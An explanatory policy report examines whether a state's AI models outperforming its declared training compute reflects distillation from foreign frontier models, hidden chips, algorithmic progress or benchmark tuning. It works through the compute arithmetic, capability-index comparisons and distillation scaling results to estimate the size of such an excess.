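# Distillation from foreign frontier models as an explanation for unexpected AI capability

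## What distillation is and why a check based on compute can miss it

Distillation means training one AI model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The technique is more than ten years old, and most uses are routine. For example, a company builds a large, expensive model and then trains a smaller one to imitate it. Verification experts worry about a different use, in which the teacher belongs to someone else and runs in another country. The student's developer then benefits from computing power that domestic accounts don't include.

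An analyst meets this as a discrepancy. A state declares a certain amount of computing power, or certain training runs (its declared compute), and one of its models performs as if the developer had used several times more. The difference, as a multiple of compute, is the capability excess, and somebody has to say where it came from. DeepSeek's R1 raised the question in early 2025: as Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts, the Chinese company came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. Four explanations deserve a hearing:

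- The state has hidden compute, meaning chips or training runs that it has not disclosed to those entitled to know of them.
- Its developers have better algorithms or better data and get more out of each operation.
- Its developers trained on the outputs of a stronger model that another state's developers built and run. This is foreign distillation.
- The test scores flatter the model, because the developer tuned it to the tests.

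This report is about foreign distillation, and the other explanations for unexpected capability matter here as alternatives to it. A real case may well involve several of them at once. Better algorithms alone can explain a good deal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the capability available from a fixed amount of compute rises rapidly over time, so a model can exceed expectations based on last year's models even if its developer has hidden nothing.

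Officials and industry insiders disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models' progress. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, cites a US official as saying Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. In the same article, two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations dispute this and list distillation as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three sources are anonymous, and the official speaks for a government that restricts chip sales to China. Test results won't settle the disagreement. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), a US think tank study mostly about the extraction of American capabilities,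 concedes that benchmark data alone cannot separate a country's own progress from gains due to distillation.

### Training compute and the stages of training

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model, in units of floating-point operations, or FLOP. A serviceable estimate needs two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of parameters, the model's adjustable values, and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 comes from the operations needed for each token. Passing a token forward through the network takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more, for a total of 6N per token. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) warn in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that the approximation is less accurate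 for small models that read long stretches of text at once. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks, N counts only the active parameters, those used for a given token. Training a model with 72 billion parameters, all active, on 10 trillion tokens takes about 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Most of that goes into pre-training, in which the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of general text. Post-training follows. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts paired with good answers, and the model learns to reproduce the answers. These datasets are small compared with the pre-training text, so this stage takes little compute. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, the model attempts problems whose solutions a program can test, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must run, and training makes attempts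 like the successful ones more likely.

In reinforcement learning, a model has to write attempts before it can learn from them, and the formula leaves out the compute this takes. Generation uses about 2N operations per token, and the model may write many attempts for each problem. According to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, generation takes most of the compute in this stage, and another model's text cannot replace it. Distillation therefore helps mainly in supervised fine-tuning, although a teacher can also write text for pre-training or grade a student's attempts.

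### The strict sense and the everyday one

The strict sense comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to move what a large network had learned into a small one. A network that sorts images gives a probability to every possible label, and the probabilities of the wrong labels carry information. One handwritten 2 looks slightly like a 3, another slightly like a 7, and the large network's outputs register the difference where the bare label "2" does not. The network computes the probabilities qᵢ from raw scores zᵢ, one per label, with the softmax function:

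qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature. At T = 1 a confident teacher puts nearly all its probability on one label, and the small probabilities hardly affect training. A higher T flattens the distribution and brings them up. Teacher and student both use the high temperature during training, and the student returns to T = 1 afterwards. The loss, which is the quantity that training drives down, is a weighted average of two terms:

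L = λ × T² × CE(p, q) + (1 − λ) × CE(y, q′)

Here CE(a, b) = −Σᵢ aᵢ log bᵢ is the cross-entropy, which for a given a is smallest when b equals a. The first term compares the teacher's distribution p with the student's distribution q, both at temperature T. The second compares the correct label y with the student's distribution q′ at temperature 1. Softening the targets scales the training signal by 1/T², and the factor of T² restores it. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with considerably less weight on the correct-label term.

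Their test on handwritten digits shows how much a small network can learn from a large one's outputs. The large network made 67 errors, and a smaller one trained in the ordinary way made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's outputs at T = 20, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test.

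A language model is also a classifier, with the next token as the label. Strict distillation in this setting means matching the teacher's probabilities across the whole vocabulary at every position in a text. The everyday sense is looser. The developer sends prompts to the teacher, keeps the text that comes back, and trains the student to predict it:

L = −Σₖ log q(yₖ | x, y₁ … yₖ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer. The whole distribution has shrunk to the single token that the teacher happened to write. Over very many samples the average comes to the same target as the strict method at T = 1, so sampled text amounts to a noisy version of the strict signal. The formula is also exactly the loss of ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Nothing in the student's arithmetic marks the text as another model's work, and an inspector who watched the chips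 would see a normal fine-tuning run.

Paid access normally permits only the looser method. Customers use a commercial model through an API, an interface that takes a prompt and returns text, sometimes with probabilities for a few of the likeliest tokens. Interconnects concludes that strict distillation is impossible under those conditions and prefers to call what developers do instead "synthetic data". Providers also withhold some of the text. By default, OpenAI does not show its models' reasoning traces, the step-by-step working before the final answer. Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably from fear of distillation, according to Interconnects. These limits don't apply to a developer that has the teacher's parameters on its own machines, as anyone can with an open-weight model.

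### One example and its compute

A November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, described by AsiaOne, reports a small-scale example of distillation. The researchers put difficult questions to OpenAI's o1 and selected about 5,000 of its answers. They translated these with GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They then used these examples to further train Qwen2.5-72B, which the Chinese company Alibaba had already pre-trained.

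Developers filter the teacher's answers because a student learns the teacher's mistakes along with its correct answers. For mathematics, the common filter keeps an answer only if its result matches a known solution. Where no such check exists, developers score the answers another way. In an April 2025 paper, for example, Alibaba researchers refined and scored responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4o before training smaller Qwen models on them. After filtering, the student predicts each token of a retained answer, the loss measures how far off the prediction was, and the training program shifts the student's parameters slightly towards the teacher's wording.

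The table shows who supplied the compute for each step. It uses illustrative round figures of 10 trillion pre-training tokens for the student and 2,000 tokens per training example.

| Step | Approximate compute | Country whose account it belongs to |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI trains the teacher, o1 | 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Epoch AI, a speculative estimate) | United States |
| o1 answers; GPT-4o mini translates | 2 × the model's active parameters, per token; sizes undisclosed | United States |
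| Researchers select and format the examples | Negligible | China |
| Alibaba pre-trains the student | 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | China |
| Researchers fine-tune the student | 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for each pass through the examples | China |

On these assumptions, the fine-tuning adds about one part in 460,000 to the student's training compute, which is too little for any declaration to detect. The teacher's 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP doesn't measure what the student gained, because five thousand answers convey only a small part of what o1 can do. AsiaOne notes that distillation neither reproduces a leading model in full nor removes the need for advanced computing power. According to a former Alibaba engineer in the same article, distillation appeals to a developer short of chips because the American model solves a problem once, in one expensive query, and the Chinese team can keep the solution and train on it repeatedly.

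### Domestic and foreign teachers

Busbridge and colleagues split the cost of distillation in a way that carries over to national accounts. With the approximation of 2N operations per token for a forward pass, their expression becomes:

total ≈ 6 × N(student) × D(student) + 2 × N(teacher) × D(student) + 6 × N(teacher) × D(teacher)

The terms stand for training the student, running the teacher to produce the student's targets, and training the teacher. When a developer distils from its own larger model, as is common, all three happen in the same country. Epoch AI treats OpenAI's "mini" models as distilled versions of larger ones, and Meta trained some of its Llama 4 models alongside a much larger one. DeepSeek distilled R1 into several Qwen2.5 models with about 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens. For the student with 32 billion parameters, one pass through those examples takes about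 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one five-thousandth of the 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for R1 itself. The student still scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics test, compared with the teacher's 79.8%.

An analyst who looked only at that student would find a large capability excess, but one who looked at China's total would find a Chinese teacher that accounts for it. Similarly, Busbridge and colleagues found that when the budget included the teacher's training, the best student always did worse than a model of the same size that used the whole budget to learn directly from text. They measured next-token prediction in models of up to 12.6 billion parameters, with students trained on the teacher's full distributions, so the result may not hold for reasoning traces. Still, it suggests that distillation saves compute mainly when somebody else has already trained the teacher, or when one teacher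 serves many students.

When the teacher is a foreign model behind an API, a count of domestic compute includes only the student's own training. The compute used to train and run the teacher appears, if at all, as a bill from a foreign company. Interconnects describes this as a way for organisations with more money than chips to effectively get more compute, and says that arranging access to "banned" American models is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of processors and setting them up. A foreign open-weight model is a mixed case because the student's developer runs the teacher domestically and only the teacher's training took place abroad.

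### Why verifiers look at capabilities at all

If distillation can upset the relation between compute and performance, a verifier might prefer to count chips and ignore performance. Most proposals start from chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the size of the pre-training run as a proxy for risk, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets its limits in total training FLOP. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains why compute appeals to verifiers. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, housed at large physical sites, and inspectors can measure it. Governments can also withhold chips in a way they cannot withhold algorithms or data, and TSMC alone makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

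Chips can be hidden, though. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors, and that detection gets much harder below that size. It cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if their owners actively conceal them. It also estimates that around a million AI chips worldwide have no traceable owner. At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each chip and 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100s deliver about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in a hundred days. That is close to Epoch AI's guess for the whole of o1, so a site near the limit of detection could train a serious model.

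Performance is a second line of evidence, because a model too good for its declared training run may have had an undeclared one. Foreign distillation weakens that inference in two ways. It can produce the same unexpected performance where no hidden chips exist (mimicking), and a state that does have hidden chips can claim distillation as the innocent explanation (masking). Inspecting the training data would help only if the inspection covered nearly all of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) aims to check a rule against 90% of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily all of it, since a developer could break a rule on the rest with very little compute. In the Shanghai example, using the same round figures, the teacher's answers and their translations make up about 0.0002% of the student's training text.

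## Measuring how far a model exceeds its declared compute

Before an analyst can decide whether distillation or hidden chips explain a model's performance, somebody has to measure how much there is to explain. The capability excess comes out of five steps:

1. Establish the model's declared compute.
2. Find the earliest leading model of equal capability (the reference model).
3. Divide the reference model's training compute by the declared compute.
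4. Divide the result by the algorithmic progress that normally happens between the two release dates.
5. Report what is left as a range.

As a formula:

excess = (C(reference) / C(declared)) / g^(t/12)

Here t is the lag between the two releases in months, and g is the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. An excess of 1 means the declared compute accounts for the performance.

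### Declared compute: DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1, which it built on V3, a month later. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek also reported its chip use, which allows a check. According to The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less*, the company used 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a variant of the H100 made to comply with US export rules. Pre-training took 2.66 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. The total is 2.788 million GPU-hours, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

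*What went into training DeepSeek-R1?* (Epoch AI, 2025) puts the H800's peak speed at about 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek mostly used. At that speed, 2.66 million hours would yield 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used about 23% of the chips' capacity. Chips in a training cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so 23% is unremarkable. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training on H800s. At those rates, the reported hours would yield between 2.2 × 10²⁴ and 5.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a range that includes the estimate from parameters and tokens.

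This shows only that DeepSeek's account is consistent. Anyone can check the parameter count because DeepSeek published V3's weights, but the token count and GPU-hours are known only from the company's own report. The Next Platform was very sceptical that such a small cluster had trained V3 from scratch and wanted to see someone repeat the run. One reason people doubted DeepSeek's figures was that Meta's older Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute and scored well below V3. Epoch AI found under-reporting implausible and attributes the difference to algorithmic progress, since Llama lacked several of V3's architectural innovations.

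An estimate for R1 also has to include reinforcement learning. Epoch AI assumes 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 attempts per question and about 4,000 tokens per attempt, or roughly 2 trillion tokens in all. At 8 operations per active parameter per token, that takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP and costs around $1 million. The numbers of questions and attempts come from DeepSeek's earlier work, and halving the number of questions would halve the compute estimate for this stage. Adding this stage to V3's pre-training gives about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1.

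### What the $5.6 million leaves out

US agencies have objected to the $5.6 million figure, which covers only the rental value of one successful training run. It leaves out earlier experiments, failed runs, staff, and the work of gathering and cleaning data. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training are also probably too few to include training the DeepSeek R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning.

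In *DeepSeek Debates*, written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compare the figure to one line in a product's bill of materials. They believe DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs and spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. The 2,048 chips in V3's cluster would be 4% of that fleet.

The two numbers measure different things, so the gap between them need not mean concealment. DeepSeek and High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, share the fleet and use it for trading, serving models to customers, research and training. Patel and colleagues count about 10,000 H100s and 10,000 H800s in the fleet, not 50,000 H100s, and mention large orders of the H20, another export-compliant variant. The 20,000 H100s and H800s alone could have supplied all of V3's GPU-hours in about six days, so very little can be inferred about the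 size of any one training run from the size of the fleet.

Denain and Wu measured how much compute AI companies normally use outside their final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending on research and development compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models and compared the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

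| Company | Research and development compute | Share spent on final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |

An inspector who knew only about the final runs would find four to ten times as much compute as expected in these companies' accounts, all of it used for ordinary research. These multiples are for spending and would be somewhat lower in FLOP, because experiments use chips less fully than final runs do. MiniMax's share depends heavily on a rough estimate for a video model, Hailuo 02, and drops to about 12% without the Hailuo models.

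If DeepSeek spent in the same proportions, it would have used $25 million to $58 million of research compute, or 12 to 29 million GPU-hours, alongside its $5.6 million run. That is only 7% to 17% of what 20,000 chips can supply in a year. Other models, customers and High-Flyer's trading used an unknown share of the rest. Whether any of this compute counts as hidden depends on what the developer had to declare. DeepSeek would have no reason to mention its other chips under a rule that covers only final training runs, but a declaration of 2,048 chips would fall far short under a rule that covers all of them.

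### Finding a model of equal capability

Individual tests are poor at matching models released a year or more apart, because the newer model often gets nearly everything right. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) gets round this by combining many tests into one scale. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, and its method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the central equation:

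expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models near its own level. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. As ECI increases from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

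Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using every available score, and reports a 90% interval for each model. The fit uses no information about compute or release dates, so an analyst can compare the results with compute without circularity. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI sets them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under a month of frontier progress. The interval for R1 runs from about 137 to 141, or almost four months of progress.

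Epoch AI measured the lag between countries by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date when the leading US model was no better, counting scores within one point as equal. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. Later measurements mostly compare open-weight models with closed ones. This is a close substitute for comparing countries because nearly all leading Chinese models have been open-weight and the leading US models have been closed.

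| Comparison | Period or release | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and US models, ECI | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Open-weight and closed models, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Kimi K3 and US models, provisional ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, furniture-assembly test | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

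The average lag of four months for early 2026 may understate how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When it required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag grew to six months. The average difference in scores was 8 points, or about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

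Assessments of Moonshot's Kimi K3 depend heavily on the choice of index. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier*, scaling01 (2026) used published test results to calculate a provisional ECI of 155.5 for K3, with a 90% interval of 153.9 to 158.2. On an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, K3 was about a month and a half behind the US frontier. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of that index, and scaling01 considers it more a measure of everyday usefulness than of general capability. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, however, argued that K3 had overturned the conventional wisdom of a six-to-eight-month lag, as quoted in Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

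A lag measured on release day also grows until the next release. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the leading US model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached 166 by September 2026. That is about ten points above scaling01's figure for K3. Release dates are an imperfect guide to when a developer had the capability. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview six weeks before its announcement in April 2026, and the leading US companies don't release all their strongest models.

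### Subtracting algorithmic progress

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) defines the compute efficiency gain as the factor by which a better method reduces the compute needed for a given capability. A follower benefits from the gains made since the reference model's release, so the calculation has to remove their effect before treating any remaining capability as unexpected.

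*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates that roughly agree. Epoch AI finds that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, which means it falls 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate about threefold from the falling price of running models, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition. Applying their rate to training compute is therefore an extra assumption. Patel and colleagues cite fourfold as the usual estimate but attribute a claim of tenfold to Amodei.

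Suppose a follower is seven months behind and has a tenth of the leader's compute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, progress accounts for a factor of 3^(7/12), or about 1.9, and the excess is 10 / 1.9, or about 5. If it falls tenfold a year, progress accounts for a factor of 3.8 and the excess is about 2.6. The table varies both the rate of progress and the lag, and keeps the compute ratio at ten.

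| Yearly fall in needed compute | 4 months behind | 7 months behind | 10 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.9 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| 4-fold | 6.3 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 10-fold | 4.6 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The 60-fold rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk. For each capability level, the analysis tracks the least training compute any model has needed to reach it and finds that this minimum halves every two months. The overall rate depends on subjective weights for the levels. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* concedes that outliers and the absence of closed models with unknown compute weaken its results, but points out that the minimum still falls 16-fold to 26-fold a year at several levels without the suspect models.

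The excess vanishes at the 60-fold rate, but that rate probably doesn't belong in the formula, at least for this purpose. Followers set many of the records for low compute, and some of them may have trained on stronger models' outputs. If so, their rate of catching up already includes the savings from distillation, and subtracting it would remove the effect under investigation. A threefold rate may err the other way, by counting as excess some of what followers gain from ordinary imitation, such as reading papers, hiring staff and copying methods that others have proved to work. A sensible calculation would use a threefold or fourfold rate for the main estimate, a tenfold rate to test how sensitive the estimate is, and the 60-fold rate only to judge whether a model is unusual among followers.

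### Spending gaps and matched training runs

The factor of ten in these examples is a gap in company spending, but the formula requires a comparison of two training runs that produced equally capable models. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (another name for Z.ai) together. That spending covers experiments and serving customers as well as training. It also changes quickly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending was growing fourfold a year by late 2026.

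Such pairs are hard to find because US developers rarely disclose their training compute. For example, the closest match to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is OpenAI's o3, for which Epoch AI lists no compute estimate. The next table uses nearby models instead, with compute estimates and index scores from Epoch AI and lags rounded to whole months.

| Follower | Reference model | Compute ratio | Lag | Excess at 3-fold | Excess at 10-fold |
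|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, ECI 133) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 (2.7 × 10²⁵, ECI 130) | 8 | 6 months | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴, ECI 148) | GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵, ECI 150) | 11 | 6 months | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶, ECI 147) | 86 | 7 months | 45 | 23 |

Comparisons with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 give results close to the one based on company spending. The comparison with Grok 4 gives an implausibly high excess, probably because xAI, its American developer, used compute wastefully. Epoch AI considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size. When several leading models are equally capable, the analyst should use the one that needed the least compute for the comparison.

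Epoch AI marks the compute figures for all three US models as speculative. For one earlier analysis, it estimated Claude 3.5 Sonnet's compute from the model's benchmark scores. Using such an estimate as a reference figure makes the calculation partly circular, because the estimate assumes the relation between compute and performance that the analyst wants to test.

Another approach is to compare the capability of models trained with similar compute. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an estimate Epoch AI is confident in, and scored 141. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reasoning model, released eleven days earlier, took an estimated 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scored 146. The Chinese model's lead equals about four months of frontier progress, but the 90% intervals overlap (135 to 148 for gpt-oss-120b and 142 to 153 for Qwen3-235B). The evidence that the Chinese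 model is more capable than a US model of similar size and date is therefore weak.

### How tuning to benchmarks inflates the excess

Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability because their questions and answers circulate online and end up in training data unless developers filter them out. Developers can also repeatedly adjust training to raise a particular score. Epoch AI warns that its index inherits these problems, and cites some evidence that developers of open-weight models tune to benchmarks more aggressively than others do.

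*How far behind are open models* (2026) measured the effect with 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. For each score threshold, it counted the months between the first closed model to pass and the first open one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones. The results for Chinese models alone were almost the same. Part of the difference between public and private tests may have other causes. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep private questions secret, and a faulty set-up can lower the scores. OpenAI has also had access to some of the FrontierMath problems, which count here as private, and this may inflate the scores of closed models.

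New tests, like private ones, are useful because developers have had no chance to prepare for them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes the furniture-assembly test, in which models reason about photographs of half-built IKEA products. The lag on this test is about seven months, longer than the general index showed in early 2026. Kimi K3 also looked weaker on hard problems outside the popular benchmarks. Moonshot's own announcement covered 35 tests, 24 of them on vision or agent tasks, and K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35. But scaling01 reports that K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older, in Epoch AI's preliminary FrontierMath results.

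Inflated scores match the follower to a later reference model, which raises the excess in two ways. A later reference usually took more compute, and the shorter lag leaves less algorithmic progress to subtract. Suppose tuning hides four months of lag, the gap between the midpoints of the public and private estimates. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading models outside China historically grew 4.8-fold a year, so a reference four months later would have used about 1.7 times as much. If algorithmic progress is threefold a year, the missing four months add another factor of 1.4. Together, the two effects multiply the excess by about 2.4.

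### Reporting the range

For Kimi K2.5, the comparison with GPT-5 gave an excess of 6.6 at threefold yearly progress and 3.6 at tenfold. Correcting for four months of benchmark inflation lowers these to 2.7 and 1.0. The full correction is probably too large, because the ECI already includes some private tests. An analyst might therefore report an excess of about three, with a range from one (no excess) to almost seven. Allowing for GPT-5's true compute to be half or double Epoch AI's speculative figure would widen the range to between 0.5 and 13. Better tests would narrow the range somewhat, but it would probably narrow more if the reference model's developer confidentially disclosed the model's compute to the verifier.

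Even if the excess were measured precisely, it could have several sources. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists the ways Chinese models may draw on American resources: smuggled chips, distillation, purchased reinforcement learning environments, espionage and returning researchers, and the use of US models as research assistants. Only the smuggled chips would be hidden compute. The formula cannot distinguish these sources from one another or from better algorithms.

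## Estimating how much compute distillation can save

Distillation could explain an excess of about three, the central estimate for Kimi K2.5, without any hidden chips if it saved the developer that much compute. Nobody has measured the saving at the scale of a leading model. Smaller experiments put rough limits on it and show that it varies enormously with the skill tested.

### Why a teacher's text is worth more than ordinary text

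Ordinary web text contains mistakes and often gives an answer without the working, but a developer can get better text from a teacher model. When DeepSeek built the dataset for R1 and its students, it applied the usual filter for correct answers and also discarded responses that mixed languages or were hard to read. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper on the model, points out that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking. A reasoning trace includes both, so the student practices every step, not just stating the result.

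Teacher text also gives reinforcement learning something to work with. In GRPO, the method DeepSeek uses, the model writes 16 attempts at each question, and training weights each attempt by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the 16) / standard deviation of the 16

If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that solves a kind of problem once in a thousand attempts will succeed at least once in 16 only 1.6% of the time. Suppose fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises its success rate to one in ten. The chance of at least one success is then 81%, so the model learns something from about fifty times as many questions, for the same compute per attempt.

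Some uses of a teacher model can improve a student while giving it almost no text to copy. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank that wants stronger measures against adversarial distillation, describes two in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). Developers use US models to clean training data and to grade a student's attempts during reinforcement learning. According to Interconnects, most distillation is processing of this kind, which condenses many tokens of a model's work into a few good training tokens.

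### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues tried to predict how good a student will be from its size, its training data and its teacher. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, first varying the students under fixed teachers, then the teachers over fixed students, and finally both. Teachers and students learned from different parts of the same collection of English web text. The measure of quality was the loss on new text, which is lower for a better model. The relation they fitted is:

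L(S) = L(T) + L(T)^(−c₀) × [1 + (L(T) / (d₁ × L̃(S)))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

L(S) is the student's loss and L(T) the teacher's, while N and D are the student's parameters and training tokens. L̃(S) is the loss the same student would reach if trained on the same amount of ordinary text. The remaining symbols are constants fitted to the results, and the formula predicts the losses to within about 1%.

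The last bracket shrinks as the student grows or trains for longer, so the student's loss gets closer to the teacher's. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. The middle factors grow as the teacher gets better relative to the student, so past a certain point a better teacher produces a worse student. This is called the capacity gap, and it means a small model may gain little from the strongest teacher available.

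Whether distillation saves compute depends on whether the compute used to train and run the teacher is counted. Busbridge and colleagues considered all four combinations. When neither is counted, distillation reaches a lower loss than ordinary training until the student's own compute passes a threshold, which rises with the student's size. Above the threshold, ordinary training does as well. Foreign distillation falls under this favourable case because an account of domestic compute excludes the teacher's training and running. Distillation therefore gets a student to a given loss with less compute, but it doesn't reduce the lowest loss a model of that size can reach.

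The experiments tested only how well models predict ordinary text, so they don't provide a compute-savings multiple that an analyst could compare with a measured excess in reasoning ability.

### Distilling R1 into smaller models

DeepSeek's own distillations of R1 come closer to what an API customer can do. *DeepSeek-R1* describes plain supervised fine-tuning on text, with two or three passes through the data, although Epoch AI describes the distillations as using the teacher's probabilities. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and three-quarters were mathematics or code. The table gives percentage scores on two tests of competition mathematics (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), one of PhD-level science (GPQA Diamond) and one of programming (LiveCodeBench).

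| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning with no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |

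The 7-billion-parameter student scores 95% as high as R1 on MATH-500 but only 69% as high on GPQA Diamond, so the estimated compute saving would be far larger on MATH-500. Epoch AI made roughly this comparison and found that the students needed several times less pre-training compute for their GPQA scores and orders of magnitude less for their math scores.

The last row is the most useful for estimating how much compute training without distillation would take. DeepSeek gave the same 32-billion-parameter base model more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, with 512 attempts per step. If those attempts were about as long as R1's examples, the run took around 7 × 10²¹ FLOP at 8 operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning on R1's text took 1.7 to 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a third as much, and produced better results than reinforcement learning on every test. DeepSeek did not apply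 reinforcement learning to the students after fine-tuning, although it expected that doing so would improve them substantially.

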